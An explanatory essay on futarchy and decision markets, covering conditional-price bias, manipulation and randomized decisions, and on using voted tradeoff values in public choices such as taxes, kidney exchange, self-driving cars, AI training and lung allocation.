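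Dynomight therefore proposed a second version in which the market may close before the organizers reveal B's nature. Each event has a 1 in 30 chance of happening each day, so the two are equally likely to come first. If the market closes first with B ahead, B contracts pay off 59 percent of the time. If the reveal comes first, they pay off or the buyer gets a refund. The fair price is 0.59/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about 74 cents. B stays ahead of A, so the organizers flip the worse coin whenever the market closes before the reveal.

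With these numbers, the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss can be much larger. If B had just a 45 percent chance of always landing heads, its price would be 62 cents by the same calculation, still higher than A's. Closing early would then lower the chance of heads from 60 to 45 percent.

Dynomight also argues that no payout formula can solve the problem as long as low prices lead to refunds. Suppose two traders agree that a trade has a 50 percent chance of going ahead and that, if it does, the coin has a 70 percent chance of landing heads. If the trade is cancelled, one trader thinks the coin would have a 10 percent chance of landing heads, and the other thinks 40 percent. Their overall estimates for the coin are 40 and 55 percent, but they expect the same payments from any contract, so they will pay the same price. This argument is correct, but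 it assumes that the organizers never flip a coin with a low price.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson agrees that both coin markets give badly biased prices and that acting on them naively would be a mistake, but disagrees about how hard this is to avoid. He calls the problem decision selection bias and says it arises only if traders set prices, new information then arrives, and the decision depends on that information. If nothing relevant can arrive between the price and the decision, adopting a policy reveals nothing that traders didn't already know.

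Hanson suggests two ways to prevent this order of events. People who know what the decision makers know should be free to trade, so that prices reflect their information. The organizers should also announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand. If nobody knows when the right time will be, the organizers can hold a market before each possible decision and include waiting as an option. In the second coin game, traders would choose each day among A, B and waiting.

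These measures are easier to apply to coins than to governments. Officials who trade on what they know could profit from keeping information secret, or make a decision because they have bet on it. A council can schedule a vote in advance, but it can't keep a mayor from learning something the night before. Letting the market decide automatically would solve that, but few governments would give up the power to stop a decision they learn is a mistake.

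Some critics argue that traders can create the bias by themselves, even if the market decides which policy is adopted. Suppose the national welfare index will be 100 if the economy does well and 60 if it does badly, with equal chances. A costly monument would lower it by 2 points either way. If traders believe the country builds monuments mostly in good times, they may value welfare at 78 with the monument and 70 without it. The market approves the monument, and nobody learns that the 70 was too low because the trades on rejection are cancelled.

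This could happen, but a trader could profit by ending it. If someone buys rejection contracts until their price passes 78, the purchases cause the rejection, so the rejection is not a sign of a bad economy. The contracts are then worth 80 on average, which is more than the trader paid. The false belief can persist only if nobody has enough money or confidence to do this, which is quite possible in a small market.

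### Lying to change the decision

Refunds also give traders a reason to lie about the options. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who wants to hire the developer more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60 percent chance and developer B an 80 percent chance. An expert thinks A's chance is 70 percent and B's is 80 percent.

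If the expert corrects A's price and leaves B's alone, the manager hires B and cancels the trades on A, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's price down to 65 percent, the manager hires A. The expert then profits from the correct forecast about A, and the false trade on B costs nothing because the manager cancels it. In the logarithmic market described earlier, with b at 100, the expert expects to gain $2.16 by lying. The manager hires A, who is 10 percentage points less likely than B to finish on time.

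*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that an expert may even promote an option because it is worse than people think. In its example, a market puts the chance of making a profit at 2/3 for a solar investment and 2/5 for a wind investment. An expert who believes solar's chance is only 1/3 will be paid for correcting that price only if the company invests in solar. The expert therefore has a reason to claim that wind has no chance of making a profit, so that the company chooses solar.

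### Deciding at random some of the time

Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing each payment by that chance. Suppose the manager hires the favorite 95 percent of the time and the other developer 5 percent of the time. If the manager hires the other developer, the expert's gain or loss is multiplied by 20. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, the expert's average payment no longer depends on who is more likely to get the job. The table shows the expert's expected profit under both systems.

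| What the expert does | Trades cancelled for the developer not hired | Payments divided by the chance of hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | $0 | $2.16 |
| Corrects A but pushes B down to 65 percent | $2.16 | −$3.26 |

With the second system, the lie about B costs $5.42 on average, so honesty is clearly better.

Chen and colleagues also prove that no market can make honest reporting strictly best if any option has no chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option that the manager will never choose, any given report earns both of them the same on average, so no payment rule can make each strictly prefer their own honest report. Dynomight's argument relies on the same gap. The result covers an expert who thinks about one forecast at a time, but experts who trade repeatedly may still try to mislead others early on.

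One drawback of random decisions is that the manager sometimes picks the worse option. A 5 percent chance of hiring someone who is 10 percentage points less likely to finish on time lowers the chance of finishing on time by half a percentage point on average. For the town's policy, a wrong decision at 2 bags per gallon loses 100 bags, so a 5 percent chance of it loses 5 bags a day on average. That is a small loss in exchange for better forecasts, but it would be reckless to build a dam or start a war at random.

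The second cost is the size of the payments. The sponsor's maximum loss in the logarithmic market, $69.31 with b at 100, rises to $1,386 for an option with a 5 percent chance and to $6,931 for one with a 1 percent chance. The average payment stays the same, but the sponsor needs the larger sum in reserve, and traders need larger deposits. The organizers can reduce this burden by running markets on 20 proposals and announcing that they will settle only one, chosen at random, so that one deposit can back trades in all 20.

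People may also doubt a promise to decide at random. Chen and colleagues admit that managers prefer faster developers and will be tempted to ignore the random result. Public officials would face even more pressure to do so, since they would have to explain to voters why they adopted a policy that everyone expected to fail.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes a less harmful version that randomly rejects 5 percent of the changes the market would otherwise have accepted. Missing a good change usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. But random rejection gives reliable estimates only of what happens without the change, so the estimates for adopting it can still be biased. Trades must also settle only on the random rejections, because a price that covers all rejections will mostly reflect the ordinary ones. If the market normally accepts half of all proposals, random rejections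 make up 2.5 percent of proposals and ordinary ones 50 percent, so fewer than one rejection in 20 is random.

An older suggestion by Hanson avoids this problem. The decision maker rolls two dice and, if both show one, flips a coin to decide. Traders bet only on what will happen if the coin decides. The chance of a coin flip is 1 in 36, and the coin picks the worse option half the time, so the method leads to a wrong decision about once in 72 cases.

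When one expert knows enough, Chen and colleagues show that the decision maker can avoid randomness by asking that expert for a recommendation and basing the payment on the result. The town could pay a consultant a fixed fee minus one cent for every bag's worth of harm, with a gallon counted as 2 bags because that is the tradeoff value the town voted for. The consultant expects to lose $31 of the fee if the town adopts the policy and $30 if it doesn't, and so earns more by honestly advising against it. But the town then relies on what one person knows.

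### How much of the dispute is about size

The two sides mostly agree on the theory. Conditional prices can differ from causal effects. Choosing the policy the market favors doesn't always prevent this, but choosing at random does. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real-world decisions by market as generally a hard problem.

Hanson thinks the bias is rarely large enough to change a decision. *Decision Selection Bias* considers a company whose traders know only the range of possible stock prices with and without the current chief executive, while the board knows the exact values. A simple version with invented numbers shows how the market can mislead. In one of two equally likely cases, the stock is worth $100 if the executive stays and $90 if not. In the other, it is worth $40 if the executive stays and $70 if not. Firing the executive is better on average, with a mean stock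 value of $80 rather than $70. But the board keeps the executive in the first case and fires them in the second, so the conditional prices are $100 for keeping and $70 for firing.

Hanson drew many other patterns of possible stock prices and found that few of them reversed the advice. That shows the bias needs special conditions, but not how common those conditions are in government. Officials often know things that traders don't, and they tend to adopt drastic policies when they expect trouble. Even a small bias can matter when the policy's effect is also small. At 2 bags per gallon, the town's two totals differ by 100 bags out of about 3,000, so a bias of 4 percent could reverse the decision.

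It is sensible to treat conditional prices like other statistics that don't come from an experiment until someone measures the bias in real policy decisions. A large gap between the prices is useful evidence, especially when the decision makers have no private information, but a small one is not a good reason to adopt a policy.

### Other objections to futarchy

The economist Tyler Cowen has objected that values and beliefs can't be separated as easily as Hanson's slogan suggests. For example, a voter may say that a gallon is as bad as 2 bags partly because they believe landfills leak a lot of methane. If the welfare measure also includes warming, the methane is counted twice, once in the vote and once in the forecast. Voting on final effects reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people also care about how a government reaches its goals. Someone may oppose searching residents'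 trash even if it would cut landfill waste, and the measure leaves out this objection unless it includes privacy.

People will also try to improve the measure without improving welfare. Suppose the town counts bags of trash, and someone proposes replacing 13-gallon bags with 25-gallon ones. Traders would correctly predict that the number of bags will fall by nearly half, and the market would approve the policy even though it removes no trash. Counting tons would prevent this particular trick. Hanson would start from gross domestic product and let representatives add measures of health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Elected officials can revise a measure after such a failure. Today's governments also chase bad statistics, but their officials can turn down an absurd proposal that would improve those statistics. Under futarchy, courts or legislators would need a similar power.

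The measure must also cover enough years. If bets pay out after 20 years, traders have little reason to care about harm in year 21. But longer bets would tie up money for decades, which few people would accept for a small expected profit.

Manipulation is a more serious danger in conditional markets than in ordinary ones. Suppose the tradeoff value is 4, so total harm is 4,900 bags with the policy and 5,000 without it. The town is about to adopt the policy, but a fuel company buys contracts until the forecast under the policy rises from 900 gallons to 930. This raises the policy's total to 5,020, and the town rejects it. The company then gets its money back, because its trades were conditional on adoption. Traders who bet against the company also get refunds, so they earn nothing for being right.

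The standard reply is that manipulators lose money to better-informed traders and so attract more of them. This is less convincing when a successful attack leads to refunds, because the manipulator then gets the money back. *Hanson on doubt and justifying beliefs using markets*, a blog post, asks how well the evidence from small experiments would apply once large firms had a financial interest in the decisions. The lasting price changes in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment suggest that the concern is reasonable. Random decisions with scaled-up payments would make a firm lose money on average if it traded to create a false forecast.

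A national measure is also too coarse for most decisions. A policy worth $30 million changes the total of a $30 trillion economy by one part in a million. On a $100 contract, that is a hundredth of a cent, too little for anyone to trade on. Blockworks's *Understanding futarchy on Solana* similarly concludes that futarchy is useful only for decisions large enough to move the price, and not for choosing an organization's mascot. With tradeoff values, traders can instead forecast the gallons and bags that a local policy affects directly, and the town can use the voted rates to convert those forecasts into a total.

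### Trials of market-based decisions

Most real decisions by futarchy have been in cryptocurrency organizations, whose members hold tokens and make decisions online. MetaDAO, the best-known platform, compares what an organization's token would be worth if a proposal passes with what it would be worth if the proposal fails. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counts 62 such decisions in nine organizations since November 2023. According to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, trading on proposals rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, and the number of projects launched on the platform grew from two to eight.

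These figures show that people will use the system with real money, but not that it leads to better decisions, because nobody knows what would have happened to the organizations without it. The token price is also an unusually easy measure to agree on, since token holders mostly want their tokens to be worth more. Blockworks reports that any three members of a six-person group can cancel or remove MetaDAO proposals, so the market doesn't have complete control.

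Optimism, another cryptocurrency organization, compared a market with a committee in 2025. Each chose five projects from the same list of 22 to receive grants of 100,000 tokens each. The goal was to increase the money that users deposited on Optimism's family of networks over 84 days. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people made 5,898 trades with play money, after the organizers filtered out 4,122 suspected bots.

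The market and the committee agreed on two projects. Deposits in the market's five choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the committee's. Most of the difference came from one project that the committee had ranked sixth, a single point short of selection. The market picked the two projects that grew most and the one that did worst. Its forecasts for its five choices totaled about $239 million, but the actual increase was roughly $31 million. Traders expected the most growth, $59 million, from Rocket Pool, whose measured deposits stayed at zero.

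The comparison was also unfair to the committee. One member complained that it had received little more than a list of names, although it normally studies how applicants plan to use the money. *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* raises the same objection to repeating the trial. Optimism replies that the committee was free to run its usual application process. Even in a perfect comparison, three differing choices on each side would be too few to show which method is better.

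A bigger problem is that traders estimated how much each project would grow if it received a grant, but not how much it would grow without one. A project that was going to grow by $50 million anyway would beat one that would grow by $20 million with a grant and not at all without it. Optimism's follow-up, the *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, found that the grants' apparent effect was no longer statistically significant after accounting for earlier growth. The market may have picked projects that were already growing. The town avoids this mistake by comparing forecasts with and without the policy.

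Manifold users also used conditional markets to play rock-paper-scissors against one person, who had chosen each move in advance, and won 4 to 3. Random play would win half the time, so this is almost no evidence that the markets helped. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets on two randomized self-experiments by the blogger, one on a time-management technique and one on vitamin D. Randomization removes the causation problem, but two results are too few to judge the forecasts.

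Research replication has provided a more informative test. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, 162 social scientists bet on whether 41 published experiments would give the same result if someone repeated them. They knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two others chosen at random. Of the top 12, 83 percent replicated, compared with 33 percent of the bottom 12. But choosing a study for replication doesn't change whether its finding is true, so the test provides little evidence about how well such markets would forecast a policy's effects.

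Replication also suits random selection, because repeating an unpromising study does no harm beyond its cost. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a design in which each study has, for example, a 5 percent chance of being repeated, and correct bets on the selected studies pay 20 times as much. A town could start with small, reversible choices, such as which of 20 neighborhoods gets a recycling program first. It could pick one at random, settle the bets on gallons and bags there, and use the results to check the forecasts before relying on markets for larger decisions.

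## Using the values in decisions

A public body uses a set of tradeoff values by converting every effect of each option into one unit and adding up the results. Suppose a city can afford one of three projects that cost the same: electric buses, a recycling depot on the edge of a forest, or the purchase of 40 acres of forest that a developer would otherwise clear. The city counts a gallon of gasoline as equivalent to 2 bags of trash and an acre of forest as equivalent to 400 bags. These values are one of the tied results for the three voters who compared these activities.

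| Project | Gasoline | Trash | Forest | Total harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric buses | 10,000 gallons saved | 2,000 bags added | no change | 18,000 bags |
| Recycling depot | 1,000 gallons added | 24,000 bags avoided | 5 acres cleared | 20,000 bags |
| Forest purchase | no change | no change | 40 acres saved | 16,000 bags |

The depot ranks first, but the city should check how much a value would have to change to alter the choice. The values must stay consistent, so changing one changes at least one other. If an acre stays at 200 gallons, the buses overtake the depot when a gallon rises to 2.17 bags. If an acre stays at 400 bags instead, they overtake it at 2.18 bags per gallon. The forest purchase overtakes the depot only if an acre rises to 489 bags.

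Raising the value of a gallon by less than 10 percent would therefore put the buses first, and the wording of a survey question can change people's answers by much more than that. The other two main tied results also put the depot first, so the tie-break doesn't matter here. But the voter who counts a gallon as 3 bags would choose the buses. When a decision is close, the wrong choice usually loses little. If the right value were 2.3 bags per gallon, with an acre still at 200 gallons, choosing the depot would lose 1,600 bags out of 21,000.

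### Setting a tax

If a gallon counts as 2 bags and the city prices the harm from a gallon at $1, it should tax a bag at $0.50. If an acre counts as 400 bags, the charge for an acre should be $200. Tradeoff values between harms determine only the ratios of these taxes and charges, so the city still needs a dollar price for one harm. It could get one by including money among the things voters compare, or by estimating one harm in dollars from official figures such as the value of a statistical life.

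With the right ratio, people avoid harm where it is cheapest to do so. If the city taxes bags at $1 instead of $0.50, someone might spend 90 cents' worth of effort to avoid a bag, while a neighbor who could save a gallon for $1.10, preventing twice as much harm, doesn't do it.

When the city sets a new tax on a harm, it should subtract any existing tax on the same harm. If the pollution from a gallon of fuel is valued at $1 and drivers already pay 40 cents for it, the new tax should be 60 cents. The city also has to consider how people will avoid the tax. Suppose a bag dumped by the roadside is as bad as five bags in a landfill. If residents respond to the tax by sending five fewer bags to the landfill but dump one of them, that one bag cancels the whole benefit.

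### When harm depends on quantity

A fixed ratio can mislead after large changes in quantity. Suppose three towns share a landfill that receives 900 bags a day. Up to 1,000 bags a day, a gallon is as bad as 2 bags. Beyond that, trash has to go to a worse site, where each bag does three times as much harm.

Each of the three towns is considering a project that would save 100 gallons a day and add 100 bags. At 2 bags per gallon, the gasoline saved by each project is worth 200 bags, so every town approves its own. Together the projects save gasoline worth 600 bags. But of the 300 added bags, the first 100 count once and the other 200 count three times, for a total of 700. Only one project was worth doing, and all three together do more harm than good, although each passed the test.

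Harm per unit can also fall. The first road through a forest may drive away most of the wildlife, and a second road beside it may do only a fifth as much damage. A planner who uses the same value for every road would count a road next to the first one as just as harmful as a road through an untouched forest.

One remedy is to vote on a separate value for each range of quantities. The towns could use 2 bags per gallon up to 1,000 bags a day and two thirds of a bag per gallon above that. Someone then has to keep a running total across the towns, so that the second town knows when the first has used up what was left of the 1,000 bags. With gasoline at $1 a gallon, the tax on a bag would rise from $0.50 to $1.50 once the total passed 1,000.

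The other remedy is to revise the values regularly. The organizers could hold a new vote every few years, and sooner if a quantity leaves its range. Revising too often would make planning harder, because a city that buys buses for 12 years needs some idea of how much a gallon will count for in year 10. If the organizers publish the values for higher and lower quantities in advance, the city can plan for both.

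### Who bears the harm

A total doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Suppose a landfill would do harm equivalent to 1 bag a day to each of 1,000 households at a northern site, or 16 bags a day to each of 50 households at a southern site. The totals are 1,000 and 800 bags a day, so the southern site looks better, even though each household there would suffer 16 times as much.

The city could give extra weight to harm that falls on heavily burdened households, and in this example any weight above 1.25 changes the choice. It could also compensate the southern households. At $0.50 a bag, each of them suffers $8 of harm a day, or $400 in all. If each northern household paid 40 cents a day, the payments would cover this harm, and the northern households would still be better off because each avoids 50 cents of harm a day. This works only if the southern residents consider money an adequate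 remedy and the city actually pays them.

Economists often base the weights on income instead. A common formula divides the median income by the household's income and raises the result to a fixed power. White House guidance from 2023 suggested a power of 1.4, which gives a household with half the median income a weight of about 2.6. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025. Income weights make the most sense when analysts measure harm by what people would pay to avoid it, because poor people can pay less to avoid the same suffering. The weights correct for this bias, which may be absent if voters have judged the suffering directly.

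There is no settled theory of how to share public harms fairly. For public goods such as parks, a standard test is whether some group could use its proportional share of influence to make all its members better off. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) explains that this test fails for landfills because a group's preferred outcome also harms people outside the group. The paper proposes two replacement tests and a rule that passes one of them in general.

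### Kidney exchange

The later papers on tradeoff values also name automated decisions as an application. A computer that has to set priorities needs a single number, but people may disagree on it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one person values the life of a 20-year-old at 1.5 times that of a 50-year-old, and another values it at 1.1 times.

Kidney exchanges are the best-developed case. Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate a kidney but isn't a medical match. An exchange uses software to find the swaps among these patient-donor pairs that allow the most transplants. Committees have usually set the priorities among patients without a systematic method. In 2018, Freedman and others presented a way to derive these priorities from public judgments. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020)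 gives the full account.

They first asked 100 people online what a policy for allocating kidneys should and should not consider. Age was the factor most often mentioned as one it should consider, with 80 mentions, though the instructions had used age as an example. Health-related behavior had 53 mentions and general health had 44. In a second survey, 289 people chose between patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem or skin cancer in remission). These features make eight types of patient, and everyone compared all 28 pairs.

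A statistical model then gave each type a score. If two types have scores p and q, the model predicts that a share p/(p + q) of people will choose the first. Freedman and colleagues fitted the scores both for each type as a whole and from the three attributes.

| Age, drinking, other health | Score for the whole type | Score from attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rare, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rare, cancer | 0.236 | 0.132 |
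| 30, frequent, healthy | 0.103 | 0.291 |
| 70, rare, healthy | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| 30, frequent, cancer | 0.036 | 0.089 |
| 70, rare, cancer | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 70, frequent, healthy | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| 70, frequent, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

These scores are not tradeoff values. The top score is more than four times the next one because most people would choose the healthier patient, but Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't make saving that patient four times as important. They also had no data on choices between different numbers of patients, such as two of one type against three of another. Their only use of the scores for whole types was therefore to break ties between solutions with the same number of transplants.

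In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62 percent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. Every type had about the same chance without the scores, but with them the top type found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom type. The three highest-scoring types gained substantially, and the three lowest-scoring types lost. Almost all of the change was among hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has blood type AB. Other pairs had good chances either way.

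Replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order made little difference, so a tie-breaking rule needs only a ranking. But the ranking is not fully certain, because three adjacent pairs in the table swap places when the model builds the scores from attributes. For example, the young heavy drinker moves ahead of the young patient with cancer. The choice of statistical model could therefore affect who gets a kidney, even with the same survey answers.

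Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and did not recommend using the scores in a real exchange. Later research has mostly made the task look harder. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) used data from the same research group to study differences between people's preferences, and Boerstler and colleagues found that individuals' answers to such questions are often unstable. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about how they would choose. Half used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent, such as counting age only above a certain point. Four changed their minds during the interview. Thirteen thought AI could be useful here, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

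### Self-driving cars

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu and others, 2018) applies a similar idea to cars that can't avoid a fatal crash. It uses answers from 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine website, where visitors choose, for instance, between hitting pedestrians and killing the passengers.

The system first estimates each person's weights for features such as the number of people at risk, their ages and whether they are crossing legally. It then averages everyone's weights into a single model. When a new dilemma comes up, the model predicts how the voters would rank the outcomes, and a voting rule picks the winner. Noothigattu and others prove that, under their assumptions, many common voting rules pick the outcome with the highest average score. The car can therefore decide quickly, without running a vote among 1.3 million models.

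Averaging here gives people with rigid views more influence, because the model assigns larger weights to someone who answers very consistently than to someone who hesitates. The visitors to the website were also volunteers, not a representative sample.

A German government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that self-driving cars should not choose between people by age, sex or other personal features, and the country's 2021 law on autonomous driving prohibits them from doing so. A survey could still help decide questions the law leaves open, such as how much extra risk a car may impose on its passengers to protect people outside it.

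### Training AI systems on people who disagree

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and fit a score to the comparisons, often with the model used in the kidney study. They then train the AI system to produce high-scoring answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and others, 2024) argues that developers should use the theory of voting to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their judgments.

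Developers who fit one score to everyone's comparisons have in effect chosen a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that standard training of this kind works like the Borda count, which awards points by rank. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. If people compare each pair equally often, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons and B wins 70 percent. B gets the higher score, although most people prefer A to B. Without C, A would have won, so whoever selects the answers for comparison can change the result.

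*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and others, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow standards that the people it affects would negotiate for its role, rather than a combination of everyone's preferences. A medical assistant, for example, should meet the standards of good medical practice even if most users prefer flattering answers. This is a good argument against letting raters vote on everything, but people will also disagree about the standards, and some procedure has to settle those disagreements.

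Research in 2025 and 2026 has tested parts of the proposal. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compared training methods mathematically and found that standard ones can leave people much less satisfied on average than the best possible policy. The worst-case guarantee is better for a method that looks for a mix of answers that no alternative would beat in a majority comparison. Also in 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people how its models should behave and revised parts of its written rules where the answers disagreed with them. The company decided which changes to accept, so this was closer to a public consultation than a vote.

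*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models reproduce people's disagreements about which patient should get a kidney. Across 14 choices, people went against the majority 17 percent of the time, while the models, from 2024 and 2025, did so 0.2 to 6 percent of the time. The models' choices mostly matched people's on age and drinking, but some models prioritized patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of what most people chose. Further training on a small set of human decisions brought the models closer to people's choices and made them more likely to express indecision, but did not fully reproduce people's uncertainty. A hospital using a model that has learned only the majority's choice would not find out from it when 45 percent of the public disagrees.

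### Adoption and compliance

No public body is known to have adopted a full system of the kind Conitzer and colleagues proposed in 2015. The closest case is probably the allocation of donor lungs in the United States. In 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, switched from a system with fixed geographic boundaries to one that adds up weighted points for each patient.

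To help choose the weights, the network used the analytic hierarchy process, asking people to compare pairs of attributes, such as medical urgency and survival after a transplant. Nearly 200 people took part, according to OPTN (2020). Of these, 44 percent were transplant hospital professionals, 31 percent were patients and 5 percent described themselves as general public or other. The network's lung committee did the same exercise, and staff converted the results into exchange rates. The table shows rates from the minutes of a later meeting, OPTN (2020). Distances are in nautical miles between the donor's hospital and the patient's.

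| Exchange rate | Policy in 2020 | Committee | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day less of expected survival while waiting | 1.2 miles | 47 miles | 27.2 miles |
| One day more of expected survival after a transplant | 0.6 miles | 16.9 miles | 29.5 miles |
| Days after a transplant that equal one day while waiting | 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

Dividing the first row by the second gives the third, apart from rounding, so the rates are consistent. Staff warned that the mileage rates hold only for longer distances, where teams fly instead of driving. One committee member, unsettled by the rates, reported that they would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers. Organizers should therefore show voters what their answers imply before the final vote.

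The exercise appears to have influenced the policy. Staff estimated that efficient placement, which depends mainly on distance, had 81 percent of the weight under the old rules. Its weight was 9 percent in the committee's answers, 10 percent in the community's, and 10 percent in the new score.

Donated lungs don't last long, so the staff placing them may skip patients near the top of the ranked list if they doubt those patients' hospitals will accept in time. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, reports that this skipping increased after the 2023 change. In November 2025, the network's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on efficient placement to 15 percent and reduce the other weights proportionally.

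The five-point change makes a given advantage in placement count 59 percent more against every other attribute. Suppose one patient leads by 3 points on medical need and access, and another leads by 2 points on placement. Under the old weights, the first patient gets the lungs. If the scales stay the same, the new weights turn these leads into 2.8 and 3 points, and the second patient gets them. In fact, the board also changed the scale for distance. Researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University modeled the change and found that it would affect nearly 24 percent of the highest-priority candidates, according to Respiratory Therapy.

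The change took effect in May 2026, although the lung committee had unanimously opposed it, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group. Critics also object that the board skipped the usual public comment. Their complaint is reasonable. HRSA's evidence is that departures rose when the new score came in, but that doesn't show that too little weight on distance caused the rise. The agency also expects the change to reduce departures but not end them. The weights came partly from a public exercise, and changing them to make staff follow the list replaces a judgment about patients with one about logistics.

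Bodies that are free to ignore shared values have less reason to follow them if others don't. In the example of two agents with one project each, suppose the shared value is one bag per gallon. At that rate, the agents' projects are worth 80 bags if neither follows it, 140 if one does and 200 if both do, so adoption by one agent achieves half the gain. But an agent that follows the value alone ends up worse off by its own priorities, because the two are in a prisoner's dilemma.

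*Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) shows that sharing one waiting list can benefit every region because fewer organs are wasted. But under a rule that treats all patients equally, regions with a large supply often give up so many organs that they would do better alone. Okada adjusts patients' priorities so that practically no region loses by joining.

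Tradeoff values could work the same way. A national government could require its agencies to use them and pay cities that would otherwise lose by taking part. It could also let officials depart from the values if they publish the reason and the tradeoff rate their decision implies. If most departures have the same practical cause, such as hospitals that answer too late, the government can fix that problem without changing the values.
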